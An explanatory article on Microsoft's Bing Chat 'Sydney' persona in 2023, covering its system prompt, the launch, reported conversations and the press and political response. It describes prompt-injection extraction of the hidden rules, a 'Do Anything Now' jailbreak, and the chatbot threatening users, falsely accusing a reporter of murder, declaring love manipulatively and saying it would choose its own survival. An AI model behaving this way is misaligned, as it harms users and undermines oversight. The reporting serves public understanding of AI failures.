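# Public and Political Response to Bing Chat's "Sydney" Persona in 2023

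## What Bing Chat was and how it was released

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. It answered questions in conversation, searched the web, and ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them, often calling itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the product. The New York Times put one such conversation on its front page, Microsoft shortened the conversations it allowed, and US senators were still bringing up the episode in September. The episode led to no binding law. Microsoft mostly called the product "the new Bing". According to its support pages, it renamed the product Copilot in Bing in November 2023.

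### How the chatbot worked

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word). Engineers run an enormous quantity of writing through it and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well. To produce a reply, it predicts one word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure gives it a fixed personality. It tends to continue a recipe or a quarrel in kind because such texts usually continue that way.

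Companies turn this raw predictor into a product mainly by fine-tuning it and writing it a system prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of material, such as sample conversations and people's judgments of which of two replies is better. It changes the model itself so that helpful and polite replies become more likely. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the company places before each conversation, hidden from the user. It does not change the model, which treats it as the start of the text it has to continue. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* calls these instructions a "metaprompt" or "system message" interchangeably. In Bing Chat's metaprompt, Microsoft addressed the model as Sydney, described it as the chat mode of Bing search, and forbade it to disclose the alias.

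A language model receives its system prompt in the same stream of text as the user's messages. Training can teach the model to give the company's instructions priority, but no hard barrier separates them from the user's text, so a cleverly worded message can get the model to ignore its instructions or print them. This technique is called prompt injection. On 8 February, one day after the launch, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu used it to make Bing Chat print its system prompt, or metaprompt, which revealed the code name. Microsoft confirmed the following week that the text was genuine, although Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, said on Twitter that the leaked versions were missing parts of the actual prompt.

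Microsoft used software called a "classifier" alongside the metaprompt, as its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Smith said the classifier sits around the model and recognises certain kinds of request, such as a user asking how to commit suicide or blow up a school, and the metaprompts then keep the model from answering. This is a sensible defence against dangerous questions, but it does much less to stop a chatbot's own manner from going wrong during a conversation about harmless subjects.

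Bing Chat also differed from the ChatGPT of the time in having access to current web pages. A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so on its own it lacks later information. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's search and AI work, explained in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* how Bing Chat addressed this. A component called the Bing Orchestrator turns the user's message into a series of search queries, runs them against Bing's index, and passes the results to the model, which uses them to write an answer with links to the pages. Microsoft called the whole system Prometheus and the use of search results in this way "grounding".

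Search results helped Bing Chat answer questions about things like train times, but they could also include news coverage of the chatbot itself. Once reporters had written about Sydney, a question about Sydney or one of those reporters could bring their articles into the text the model was continuing. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, but it could retrieve published accounts of earlier ones, and there were more of these to find as people wrote more about its odd behaviour.

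### Sydney before the launch

The code name Sydney is older than ChatGPT. Caitlin Roulston, a Microsoft spokesperson, told The Verge in February 2023 that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models", which Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, a Fortune report (Mollman, 2023), reprints the statement. Microsoft told Futurism, less precisely, that the tests had begun "more than a year ago". Parakhin added on Twitter that the test markets were mostly India and Indonesia, that the first version had used Turing-Megatron, a language model predating the OpenAI partnership's newest work, and that the team had gradually moved to OpenAI's best model. According to Ribas, OpenAI shared that model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022.

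On 23 November 2022 a user in India, posting as Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney. According to the post, the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that this was useless and nobody would listen, adding, "You are irrelevant and doomed." An offer to share screenshots drew the answer that Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid". The software developer Simon Willison (2023) linked to the thread on his blog and noted that it predated ChatGPT's release by a week. He also described the chatbot's fixation on an invented battle between its creator and "Sophia".

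Fortune could not authenticate the exchange, and Microsoft did not comment on it when Mollman asked. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote that he first suspected a hoax, but that it was not one. The best evidence that he is right is the date. The public did not know the name Sydney in November 2022, so a hoaxer would have had to guess both the code name and the style of reply that testers in other countries reported three months later. Microsoft has since taken down the forum, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

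It is less clear which model wrote those replies. Microsoft's February statement mentions only "earlier models", while later accounts, discussed below, say the Indian tests in 2022 used an early GPT-4. Gupta may have been talking to one of the earlier models or to GPT-4.

The complaint matters because Microsoft's defence in February was that it could not have known. Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Kevin Roose, the Times columnist whose conversation had made the front page, that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of the lab, but Gupta's report came from a field test and was posted on Microsoft's own website. Ben Schmidt, the data-visualisation specialist who spotted the thread, remarked that the Microsoft representative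 who answered it had "no idea what's going on". Most likely, the complaint reached support staff who had never heard of Sydney and went no further. A single forum post was also weak evidence for predicting what followed.

### Who approved the tests

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. According to a Microsoft policy document, the company follows this joint review with its own review of the model as built into a product. Several accounts published since 2025 agree that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 before the joint board had approved it.

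The Wall Street Journal reported this in 2025, and Windows Central, a news site that covers Microsoft, summarised the story. The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Farrow and Marantz found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance.

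The strongest evidence about the release is court testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The press report *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the testimony of a former OpenAI employee named Campbell, who said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. She cited this as a failure of process. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried that skipping the procedure for a fairly harmless model would set a precedent for later ones.

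According to the Journal, the Indian test was also one of the causes of Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, because the board had not known about it. Altman returned within days after most of the staff protested. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the four board members who voted him out, explained that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations the four "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", as quoted in Fortune (2024). She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied in a statement carried by BNN Bloomberg (2024) that an independent review had found the dismissal was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security".

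Taylor's statement and the Journal's story can both be true, because Toner's complaint was about candour. Directors have reason to distrust a person who should have told them about a test and didn't, whether or not the test was dangerous. The public knew none of this in February 2023, and senators who discussed Bing Chat that year did not know that the companies had a safety board or that Microsoft had bypassed it in India.

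### The launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users about two months later. Microsoft was unusually well placed to profit, since it had been OpenAI's partner since 2019, had put billions of dollars into the company, and owned a search engine that few people used. Google, which dominated search, had announced its own chatbot, Bard, but had not yet opened it to the public, as 9to5Google noted that week.

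On the day of the launch, Bass (2023) wrote for Bloomberg that Microsoft aimed to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers in search. *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (Goldman, 2023) quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying at the event in Redmond, "The race starts today," and "We're going to move fast." The service would be free and would carry advertising from the beginning.

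In its announcement, Microsoft (2023) estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches went unanswered. It promised a "next-generation" OpenAI model that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, but did not name the model. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on it. Bing's testers had therefore been using GPT-4 for up to five weeks before Microsoft identified the model. By May, Microsoft (2023) was naming GPT-4 in its promotion of the product.

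In the announcement, Microsoft also said that its teams were working on misinformation, content blocking, data safety and harmful or discriminatory content. These were predictable concerns for a company that had released Tay in 2016, a Twitter chatbot that began posting racist and sexist messages soon after its debut and was quickly withdrawn. Scott called that debacle a catalysing event for the company. Parakhin later said that preparations for Sydney had likewise concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual responsible-AI concerns. The team had apparently not been looking for a chatbot that would become hostile to users or make romantic advances to them.

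### How many people had access

On 7 February, anyone could visit Bing.com and try a few sample questions. The full chatbot was a limited desktop preview with a waiting list, and Microsoft promised to extend it to "millions in the coming weeks". Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, announced on 9 February that more than a million people had joined the list within 48 hours (BGR, *Over A Million People Have Signed Up*, 2023). Six days later he wrote that the list had "multiple millions" of people and that Microsoft was admitting them gradually each day, in 169 countries. He said the company gave priority to people who had made Bing and Microsoft's Edge browser their defaults and installed the Bing app (Windows Central, *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet*). The queue was therefore also a way to win customers from Google.

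When the strange conversations took place, Microsoft had not said how many people had access to Bing Chat. Its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, referred only to "a select set of people". About two weeks after the launch, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* that it had let more than one million people off the waiting list.

Seven months later, Smith gave a much smaller number under oath. Senator Josh Hawley asked him why Microsoft let 13-year-olds use a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Smith answered that the journalist had spent two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day trying to break a system then open to "only 20,000 people".

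The two figures could both be right, but only if the number of users grew fifty-fold in about a week, from 20,000 on 14 February to more than a million, while Microsoft was discovering how badly long conversations could go. That is possible, given the size of the waiting list and the pressure to shorten it. But Smith was speaking from memory and defending the company, and he was imprecise about another detail in the same answer. He said Microsoft had fixed the problem "the next day", but the limits on conversation length arrived on 17 February, three days after the conversation and one day after the Times published it. His 20,000 also leaves out the people in India and Indonesia who had used earlier versions of Sydney. The testers in mid-February probably numbered in the tens of thousands, possibly somewhat more, and certainly far fewer than the millions Microsoft was advertising as interested.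 They were also an unusual sample, because many were reporters, academics and programmers, who were likely to push a new chatbot hard and publish its responses.

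## What the chatbot said to its testers

### The hidden instructions

Some testers began by asking Bing Chat about itself. Liu's prompt injection on 8 February produced a long list of rules that described Sydney in the third person, and Willison (2023) posted lines from it the next day. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Munich, got much the same list at about the same time by claiming to be an OpenAI developer and asking the chatbot to print "the full Sydney document" without searching the web. Ruling out a search was sensible because Liu's version was already online and the chatbot might have found it.

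Willison (2023), in *Bing*, printed the full list of Sydney's rules and reasoned that the model had not made it up, since several people had extracted nearly identical wording in different ways. Some of the rules concern style, such as the requirement that replies be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Others limited Sydney to three searches per turn and required it to decline jokes that might hurt a group of people and to treat its rules as "confidential and permanent". Roulston, the Microsoft spokesperson, called the rules "part of an evolving list of controls", BGR reported. Several phrases from the rules also appear in the chatbot's stranger replies.

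### The argument about the year

On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where *Avatar* was showing. The chatbot took this to mean the 2009 film, so the user specified the sequel, *The Way of Water*. The chatbot replied that the sequel was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. The user then asked for the date, and it correctly answered 12 February 2023.

Those two answers contradicted each other, and when the user pointed this out, the chatbot withdrew the correct one. It apologised, changed the year to 2022 and advised waiting ten months for the film. When the user said that their phone showed 2023, it suggested that the phone might have a virus. When the user mistyped the year and offered reasons to believe it was 2022, the chatbot refused to hear them, although they would have supported its own position. After more corrections it wrote "You have not been a good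 user" and added that it had been "a good Bing". It ended by telling the user to apologise, drop the subject or start again "with a better attitude", and supplied buttons for the first two.

The user had only asked for an *Avatar* showtime and corrected a mistake. The evidence is a set of screenshots, which Willison admitted looked like a prank. He decided they were real because they matched other reports and the user's posting history looked ordinary. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, gave a better reason to believe them by repeating the experiment with *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) reports that the chatbot again insisted the year was 2022 and told Hutchins that he was "confused or delusional". Dazed reported that it also argued with a technology journalist about the history of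 his own high school. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* gives the best-known line of the *Avatar* exchange as "You have been a bad user", which is not what the screenshots show.

Another Reddit user, yaosio, asked whether the chatbot could remember their previous conversation. It claimed that it could, then produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out and asked how it felt about not remembering, it said it felt sad and scared. When the user explained that its makers had designed it this way, it questioned its purpose without being asked to: "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

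### The threat to Marvin von Hagen

Five days after obtaining the rules, von Hagen asked the chatbot about himself. He had been joking with friends about what AI systems probably thought of each of them, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. In the version Willison transcribed, he asked what it knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him.

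The chatbot searched for von Hagen's name and found his university, his Twitter account and his posts about its rules. It called him curious and intelligent but also a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It answered his last question with "My rules are more important than not harming you", which sounds less sinister in context because he had asked it to choose between the two.

It also promised not to harm him "unless you harm me first", or unless he asked for harmful content. In that case, it would add a disclaimer, summarise search results harmlessly or perform a similar, harmless task. This repeats the safety section of its hidden instructions almost word for word, so part of what reads as a threat is a garbled refusal policy. It also threatened to report him to the authorities if he hacked it again, and thanked him for using Bing Chat.

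Von Hagen (2023) quoted three of these lines in a tweet on 14 February, and BGR's *ChatGPT in Microsoft Bing threatens user* mentions two screenshots as evidence. In the Post's version, the chatbot calls him a threat to its "security and privacy", while in TIME's it asks him to respect its boundaries. Von Hagen evidently asked the question more than once. In another screenshot, described in Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, he asked whether his survival mattered more than the chatbot's, and it replied that it would "probably choose" its own. Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user* relays an exchange, retold by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the chatbot listed von Hagen's birthday and the date he joined Twitter. The article also mentions a threat to expose personal information that could ruin users' reputations.

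The chatbot made similar remarks about Liu and von Hagen to other people. It told The Verge's staff that Liu had harmed it, and it accused users of lying when they explained that publishing its weaknesses could make it more secure. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reports that Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, got the chatbot to vow revenge on von Hagen, and that it then called Thompson a "bad researcher". When a reporter from Tom's Hardware asked who had harmed it, it named both students. Futurism reported that the chatbot also told him it could sue its enemies for violating its "rights and dignity as an intelligent agent".

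### Kevin Roose's two hours

Roose spoke to the chatbot for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. His is the best-documented conversation because the Times published all 61 of his messages and all but three of the replies. The software erased those three as they appeared, and only Roose's short summaries of them survive. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone to test its limits, and readers can see in the transcript where he did so.

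For the first 14 messages, Roose was talking to a cheerful search assistant. It gave its name as Bing and declined to reveal its code name, and when Roose suggested Sydney, it asked how he knew. It would not show him its rules, but it wrote that it felt good about them and didn't want to change any. When he asked what new ability it would like, it said it wanted to see images. He then asked whether it was anxious and what stressed it out. It replied that harmful requests made it sad and angry, and gave the example of someone asking for a joke that could hurt a group of people. The example matched one of its hidden rules, and the chatbot almost certainly made the incident up, since it had no memory of other conversations.

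In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up Carl Jung's "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide and repress. The chatbot summarised Jung from search results and wrote that it did not think it had anything to repress, although perhaps it did. Roose asked it to "tap into that feeling" and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It first warned that "this is not the real me" and then described what its shadow self would feel, if it had one. In lines that later made headlines, it wrote that it was tired of being a chat mode and of being controlled by the Bing team, and that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It also wrote that it wanted to break its rules. Roose praised its honesty and asked who its shadow self would most like to be, and it answered that it would like to be human.

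The chatbot had used the word "destroy" in its list of wishes, but Roose asked for a specific destructive act. It began a list that included hacking and propaganda, but the list vanished, and the chatbot refused to show it again when he asked. He then rephrased the question as a hypothetical, assuring it twice that it was breaking no rules, and it repeated his assurances before answering. This second list, which survives, includes deleting the data on Bing's servers, using fake accounts to bully and scam people, sabotaging other chatbots and manipulating users into dangerous acts. When Roose asked for something "darker, and even more extreme", it wrote about making a deadly virus, getting people to argue until they killed each other, and stealing nuclear codes, and the software erased that too.

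At this point the chatbot asked to change the subject. Roose urged it, "as a friend", to keep going. It called him pushy and manipulative and asked him to go away. He apologised, asked whether they could be friends and proposed a lighter topic, its favourite employees at Microsoft and OpenAI.

The chatbot named Nadella, Altman and GPT-3, a language model, among its makers. Asked about junior staff, it gave Alice, Bob and Carol, names often used in computer-science examples, and told a story about Alice baking a cake with salt instead of sugar. When Roose said he could not find these people on the companies' websites, it said they used false names with it. He called this unfair and asked how it felt. It replied that its makers were lying to it and hurting it, a grievance Roose had partly suggested.

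He next asked what it could do without any rules, and it wrote that it could hack into any system on the internet. When he asked how, it described persuading bank employees to hand over customer data and nuclear plant workers to hand over access codes. This was the third reply the software erased. He asked it to repeat the answer within its rules, and it did so without the details, then asked whether he believed it, trusted it and liked it.

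Roose replied that he trusted and liked the chatbot. It offered him a question, a secret or a hug, and he chose the secret, "something you've never told anyone". After some delay it wrote that it was really Sydney, "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex", and that it was in love with him. The claim about Codex was wrong, since Codex was OpenAI's model for writing computer code and Bing Chat ran on GPT-4.

Roose described the chatbot's declaration of love as coming "out of nowhere", which was partly true. He had never mentioned romance, but he had spent an hour coaxing the chatbot to be vulnerable and had just asked it for a secret. An essay archived in the AI Incident Database compares the whole conversation to improvised theatre, in which each actor accepts the other's premise and adds to it. The comparison fits the first hour well but not the second, because Roose spent much of it rejecting the premise.

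He asked some follow-up questions about why it loved him, but he also told it that he did not believe it, that this was weird, and that it might be trying to manipulate him. When he asked about its new responsibilities in a search engine, it replied that it hated them and cared only about him. He objected that it did not know his name, and it answered that it knew his soul. When he said he was uncomfortable and wanted to change the topic, it proposed talking about love.

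Roose then mentioned that he was married. The chatbot replied, without any evidence, that he and his spouse did not love each other. When he said that they had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, it called the dinner boring. Roose wrote in his column that the chatbot had tried to convince him to leave his wife, and Hawley later repeated the charge in the Senate. No sentence in the transcript tells him to leave her, but the chatbot did write that he wanted and needed to be with it, so Roose's summary is a fair interpretation.

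Roose tried changing the subject to films, science fiction and programming languages, but the chatbot returned to love in each answer. Finally he asked it to switch to search mode and help him buy a rake. It gave sensible advice on materials, handles and kinds of garden debris, and did not mention love. Roose thanked it, calling it Sydney, and it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. When he answered, "no, but i get the feeling you do," it wrote that it just wanted to love him and be loved by him.

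### Webcams, insults and blackmail

By 15 February The Verge had reported that the chatbot told one of its staff it had watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams, had seen them flirting and complaining about their bosses, and could turn the cameras on and off without their noticing. The chatbot was responding to a request for a "juicy story", according to Tangermann's *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams*. The Verge conceded that its user had been steering the conversation, so the exchange is better evidence of what the chatbot would invent on request than of unprovoked hostility. The same day the chatbot told Nathan Edwards, a reviews editor at The Verge, that it had spied on a developer, fallen in love with the developer and committed a murder.

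Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, had written about errors in AI search engines on 9 February. When the AP questioned the chatbot on 15 February, it complained about the agency's past coverage and accused the reporter of lying. According to the AP's account, published by NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, the chatbot denied its mistakes when O'Brien challenged it on them and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. It became more hostile when he asked it to explain itself. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, called him "one of the most evil and worst people in history" and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. It also wrote that he was short, with an ugly face and bad teeth.

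Microsoft blamed such behaviour on sessions of 15 or more questions, but the AP saw the chatbot turn defensive after only a handful. At one point it produced a toxic answer, erased it within seconds and offered a "fun fact" about the full name of Cap'n Crunch, a breakfast-cereal mascot. When the AP asked about the episode the next day, the chatbot replied that it did not recall any such conversation and called it "very extreme and unlikely". Because the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, its denial was not evidence of whether the insults had occurred. The evidence for them is the AP's account and the lines it quoted.

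Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted his exchange on 16 February, the day Roose's column appeared. The chatbot had written, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and added that it could expose and ruin him. The messages then disappeared, but Lazar had recorded his screen, and a recording is harder to fake than a screenshot. In his caption, which My Modern Met reproduces, Lazar wrote that the chatbot threatened to kill him "for exposing its plans" to Roose. TIME's quotation contains no death threat. TIME also printed the reply without the messages that led up to it, so it is harder to judge how far Lazar provoked the chatbot than how far Roose did.

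Some other conversations were milder. Axios reported that the chatbot told a Digital Trends journalist it wanted to be human and to have emotions and dreams. When a Post reporter called it Sydney, it became defensive and ended the conversation.

### What it could actually do

Bing Chat could not carry out any of these threats. It could only search the web and write replies, so it could not turn on a webcam, send an email, file a lawsuit or report anyone to the police. Its hidden instructions described its action as "limited to the chat box", and nothing testers reported suggests otherwise. Axios wrote that it "almost certainly" could not spy on anybody, and Roose told his readers that it could only talk about the destructive acts it listed.

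Testers who pressed the chatbot for practical details did not get them. When the reporter from Tom's Hardware asked how it would harm its enemies, it gave him suicide-prevention resources. In Roose's transcript, shortly after claiming that it could hack into any system on the internet, it wrote that it did not know how, why or when it would do so.

Its threats to expose people were also weak. Its information about von Hagen came from public web pages, and its reply appeared only on his screen until he published it. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel at risk, because the tool's capabilities were limited, but that he was "scared in the long term".

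The chatbot's words could still affect the people reading them. The software's filter often removed a threat only after the user had seen it, and a false accusation of murder is damaging even if the chatbot can't act on it. O'Brien knew that the chatbot could not think or feel, but he told NPR that he was still "deeply unsettled", as WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) reports. Roose had trouble sleeping, and wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He worried instead that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things.

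## How the press covered it and what the public thought

### From Reddit to the front page

The story took five days to get from Reddit, where the argument about *Avatar* appeared on 12 February, to the front page of the New York Times. Specialist reporters covered it first. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists the early coverage by date, and the first three items are by Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, a technology news site. Edwards covered the launch on 7 February, Liu's prompt injection on 10 February and, on 14 February, the chatbot's reaction to his own reporting.

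That last story also began on Reddit. On Monday 13 February a user called mirobin wrote that Sydney "gets very hostile" when prompted to look up articles on Liu's trick, and mentioned Ars Technica's. *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article*, a draft encyclopaedia entry on the forum LessWrong, records the comment and Ars Technica's follow-up. beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* includes an extract in which Edwards reports that, over several days, testers had found that pushing the chatbot hard could make it seem frustrated or sad, or make it question its existence. Readers who had seen only one strange screenshot could now see that other people had similar ones.

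The same day, Fortune published its first account, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023), which brought the screenshots to general business readers. People kept using the word "unhinged", and when The Verge asked the chatbot about it, the chatbot called the description unfair and the conversations "isolated incidents".

The Verge's 15 February story did the most to show that the screenshots were probably real. The Verge acknowledged that nobody could confirm all of them, partly because a chatbot answers the same question differently each time and partly because Microsoft kept changing this one. But it believed many were real because experts it trusted had posted some, there were screen recordings, and its own staff had obtained similar replies. By the next day, the Pakistani daily The Express Tribune had retold the story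 in *Microsoft Bing is being called an ‘emotionally manipulative liar’* (2023).

The Associated Press then reported the insults to O'Brien. Local newspapers and television stations across the United States carry the agency's stories, so its account reached many people who don't read technology sites.

Roose's column went online on Thursday 16 February and onto the front page the next day. He told Derek Thompson, host of the podcast Plain English, that he started the conversation with Bing because he had been seeing screenshots on social media of people testing the chatbot's limits. Earlier stories had quoted excerpts, but the Times printed a transcript of about 10,000 words, which let readers judge the exchange for themselves. A week before the column, Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He now wrote that it was "not ready for human contact".

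Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) paired Kevin Roose with Ben Thompson, who had been unimpressed by Bing's search feature but found two hours with the chatbot "positively gripping". Both men came to think that Google had less to fear from Microsoft than they had supposed. Roose objected to Sydney but still called the search features "amazingly capable and often very useful".

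The Washington Post followed on 17 February with *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), which opened with von Hagen. The Post also interviewed the chatbot. According to the music critic Ted Gioia's newsletter, The Honest Broker, the chatbot reacted badly when the reporter told it that the conversation was on the record, and complained that journalists "can be biased and dishonest sometimes". TIME's article, published the same day, treated the episode mainly as evidence about the safety of future AI, which the earlier stories had mostly not discussed.

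The story then reached television. On the evening of 18 February, the cable channel NewsNation interviewed Willison live because his blog post on the chatbot had gone viral. *I talked about Bing and tried to explain language models* (Willison, 2023) includes a picture of the broadcast, with the caption "Bing's new chatbot declares it wants to be alive" under his face. He had gone on air to correct roughly that impression.

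The story did not divide people by party. The Daily Wire's *Users say Microsoft's AI-powered chatbot gaslights and abuses* covered it for conservatives and Daily Kos' *NYT jaw dropping conversation with Bing* covered it for liberals, and the tone of both was mostly astonishment. This was unusual for an AI story that month. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) describes a blog post about how AI systems should behave, which OpenAI published on 16 February, the day of Roose's column. The post dealt largely with political bias, which conservatives were complaining about after ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden and declined to write one about Donald Trump.

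### Four versions of the story

Many people found the chatbot funny. The Verge quoted a Twitter user who wrote, "Bing is so unhinged I love them so much". PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* compared it to the sarcastic computer that torments the player in the video game Portal, and to a teacher who scolds a child over a misunderstanding. Kevin Roose called the chatbot's statement "I have been a good Bing" an "instant iconic line in the history of technology". Somebody brewed a craft beer named Sydney Loves Kevin.

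The comic coverage suited Microsoft. TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft's Business* quotes an employee who thought it a win that people were writing about Bing at all, and who found it funny that the chatbot would argue about the year. Google had lost $100 billion of market value within hours when its chatbot Bard got a question wrong in a demonstration. People expected little of Bing, so its mistakes cost Microsoft much less. But the *Avatar* argument was easier to laugh at than Lazar's recording or the false accusation of murder.

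Other outlets presented a creepy machine with wishes of its own. Headlines grouped on Google News included one by Stacy Liberatore saying that the chatbot wanted to unleash "destruction" on the internet and one by Joe Silverstein listing its wishes to be alive, steal nuclear codes and create a deadly virus. These headlines left out that the chatbot was describing a hypothetical shadow self. Roose was more careful than the people who summarised him. He wrote that Sydney was not sentient and that his questions might have made it more likely to answer strangely. But he also described it as a "moody, manic-depressive teenager" trapped in a search engine, and that phrase spread more widely than his caveats.

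Several technology writers objected to this treatment. In a tweet he later deleted, Edwards called it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had feelings. He was blaming the design as well as the coverage, since the chatbot itself wrote that it was sad. IT Brew's *Bing's off-the-rails 'Sydney' chatbot shows limits of language models* (2023), written for corporate IT staff, said the program had none of the thoughts or desires it expressed, then discussed the risks for business.

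Harsher criticism concerned Microsoft's haste. The Times podcast The Daily titled its episode on Roose's conversation *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast.* (2023), and the show notes quote him as saying that "Something is not right." Gioia blamed a "heedless rush to make money". Paul Thurrott, who has covered Microsoft for decades, had disliked the launch event because Mehdi played recordings of the chatbot instead of using it live. In *Liar*, Thurrott called the result an "epic failure" that made the decision to release the chatbot even more troubling.

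Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR, according to WHYY, that companies face a trade-off because one that tries to anticipate every kind of conversation will lose to its competitors, and that it is very unclear where to draw the line. He still thought Microsoft had drawn it in the wrong place and called the release "not a responsible way to release a product". Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi answered that testers had produced only "a handful of examples out of many, many thousands" and that a company has to try a product on customers to find such cases.

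Mehdi's reply is weaker than it sounds. Nobody outside Microsoft could check how many conversations had gone wrong, and his figure of a million testers included people who joined after the company shortened the conversations. The critics who blamed haste had better evidence, much of it from Microsoft, whose chief executive had announced a race on the day of the launch. Mollman added Gupta's complaint from India on 24 February, which made it harder to believe that nobody could have known. The critics' case would have been stronger if they had known about the bypassed safety board.

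TIME published the most alarming interpretation, from Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Leahy argued that a fault in ordinary software is a mistake in rules a programmer wrote, whereas a language model gets its behaviour from training on text. Nobody at Microsoft had written code telling Sydney to threaten a student. "We cannot bound what these systems do at all," he said. In his view, fine-tuning only puts a smiling mask on something alien, and an unexpected prompt can knock the mask off. He called Sydney a "warning shot" and expected companies to build more such systems, with internet access and a better understanding of their users, until some became a danger to humanity's existence.

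The first half of this is right, and even Microsoft did not claim to know why the chatbot had declared its love for Roose. But Narayanan told TheWrap by email that Microsoft could "easily" mitigate the problems. ChatGPT is evidence for his view, because it used similar technology and seldom insulted anyone. If a company can prevent such behaviour with ordinary care, then Sydney was mainly a case of careless release. Leahy could reply that users had got round ChatGPT's restrictions too, with prompts such as "Do Anything Now", which told it to ignore its rules. Both men can be right about 2023, because good training made bad behaviour much rarer but did not eliminate it. How reassuring that is depends on what the system can do. Bing Chat could only write, so the case for alarm rested on later systems, and Sydney provided little evidence about those.

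Some readers blamed the reporters. *AI #1*, a roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, has a section jokingly headed "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story", as if the chatbot were an interview subject whom Roose had tricked. The criticism is partly fair, since Roose did coax the answers out, but it doesn't apply to the user who wanted a cinema listing. Mowshowitz didn't play the matter down, and noted that "a bunch of people who had not previously freaked out are now freaking out".

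### How long people paid attention

The most precise figures on public interest are estimates of Bing app downloads from the analytics company Apptopia, reported by TheWrap. By these estimates, downloads rose from a little over 10,000 a day before the launch to more than 267,000 on a single Saturday, close behind Google's 305,000. TheWrap suggested that the astonishing screenshots would bolster the surge, but that Saturday was 11 February, a day before the *Avatar* exchange and three days before Roose sat down with the chatbot. The downloads reflect interest in the new Bing, and Microsoft was also moving people up the waiting list if they installed the app, but they don't show that Sydney attracted users. TheWrap also wrote that search interest in Bing was spiking, but gave no number.

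Thurrott's estimate that Bing had dominated the news cycle for "the past 10 days or so" has the same problem, because he wrote in the week after the launch and his estimate includes the launch coverage, which treated Bing as a triumph.

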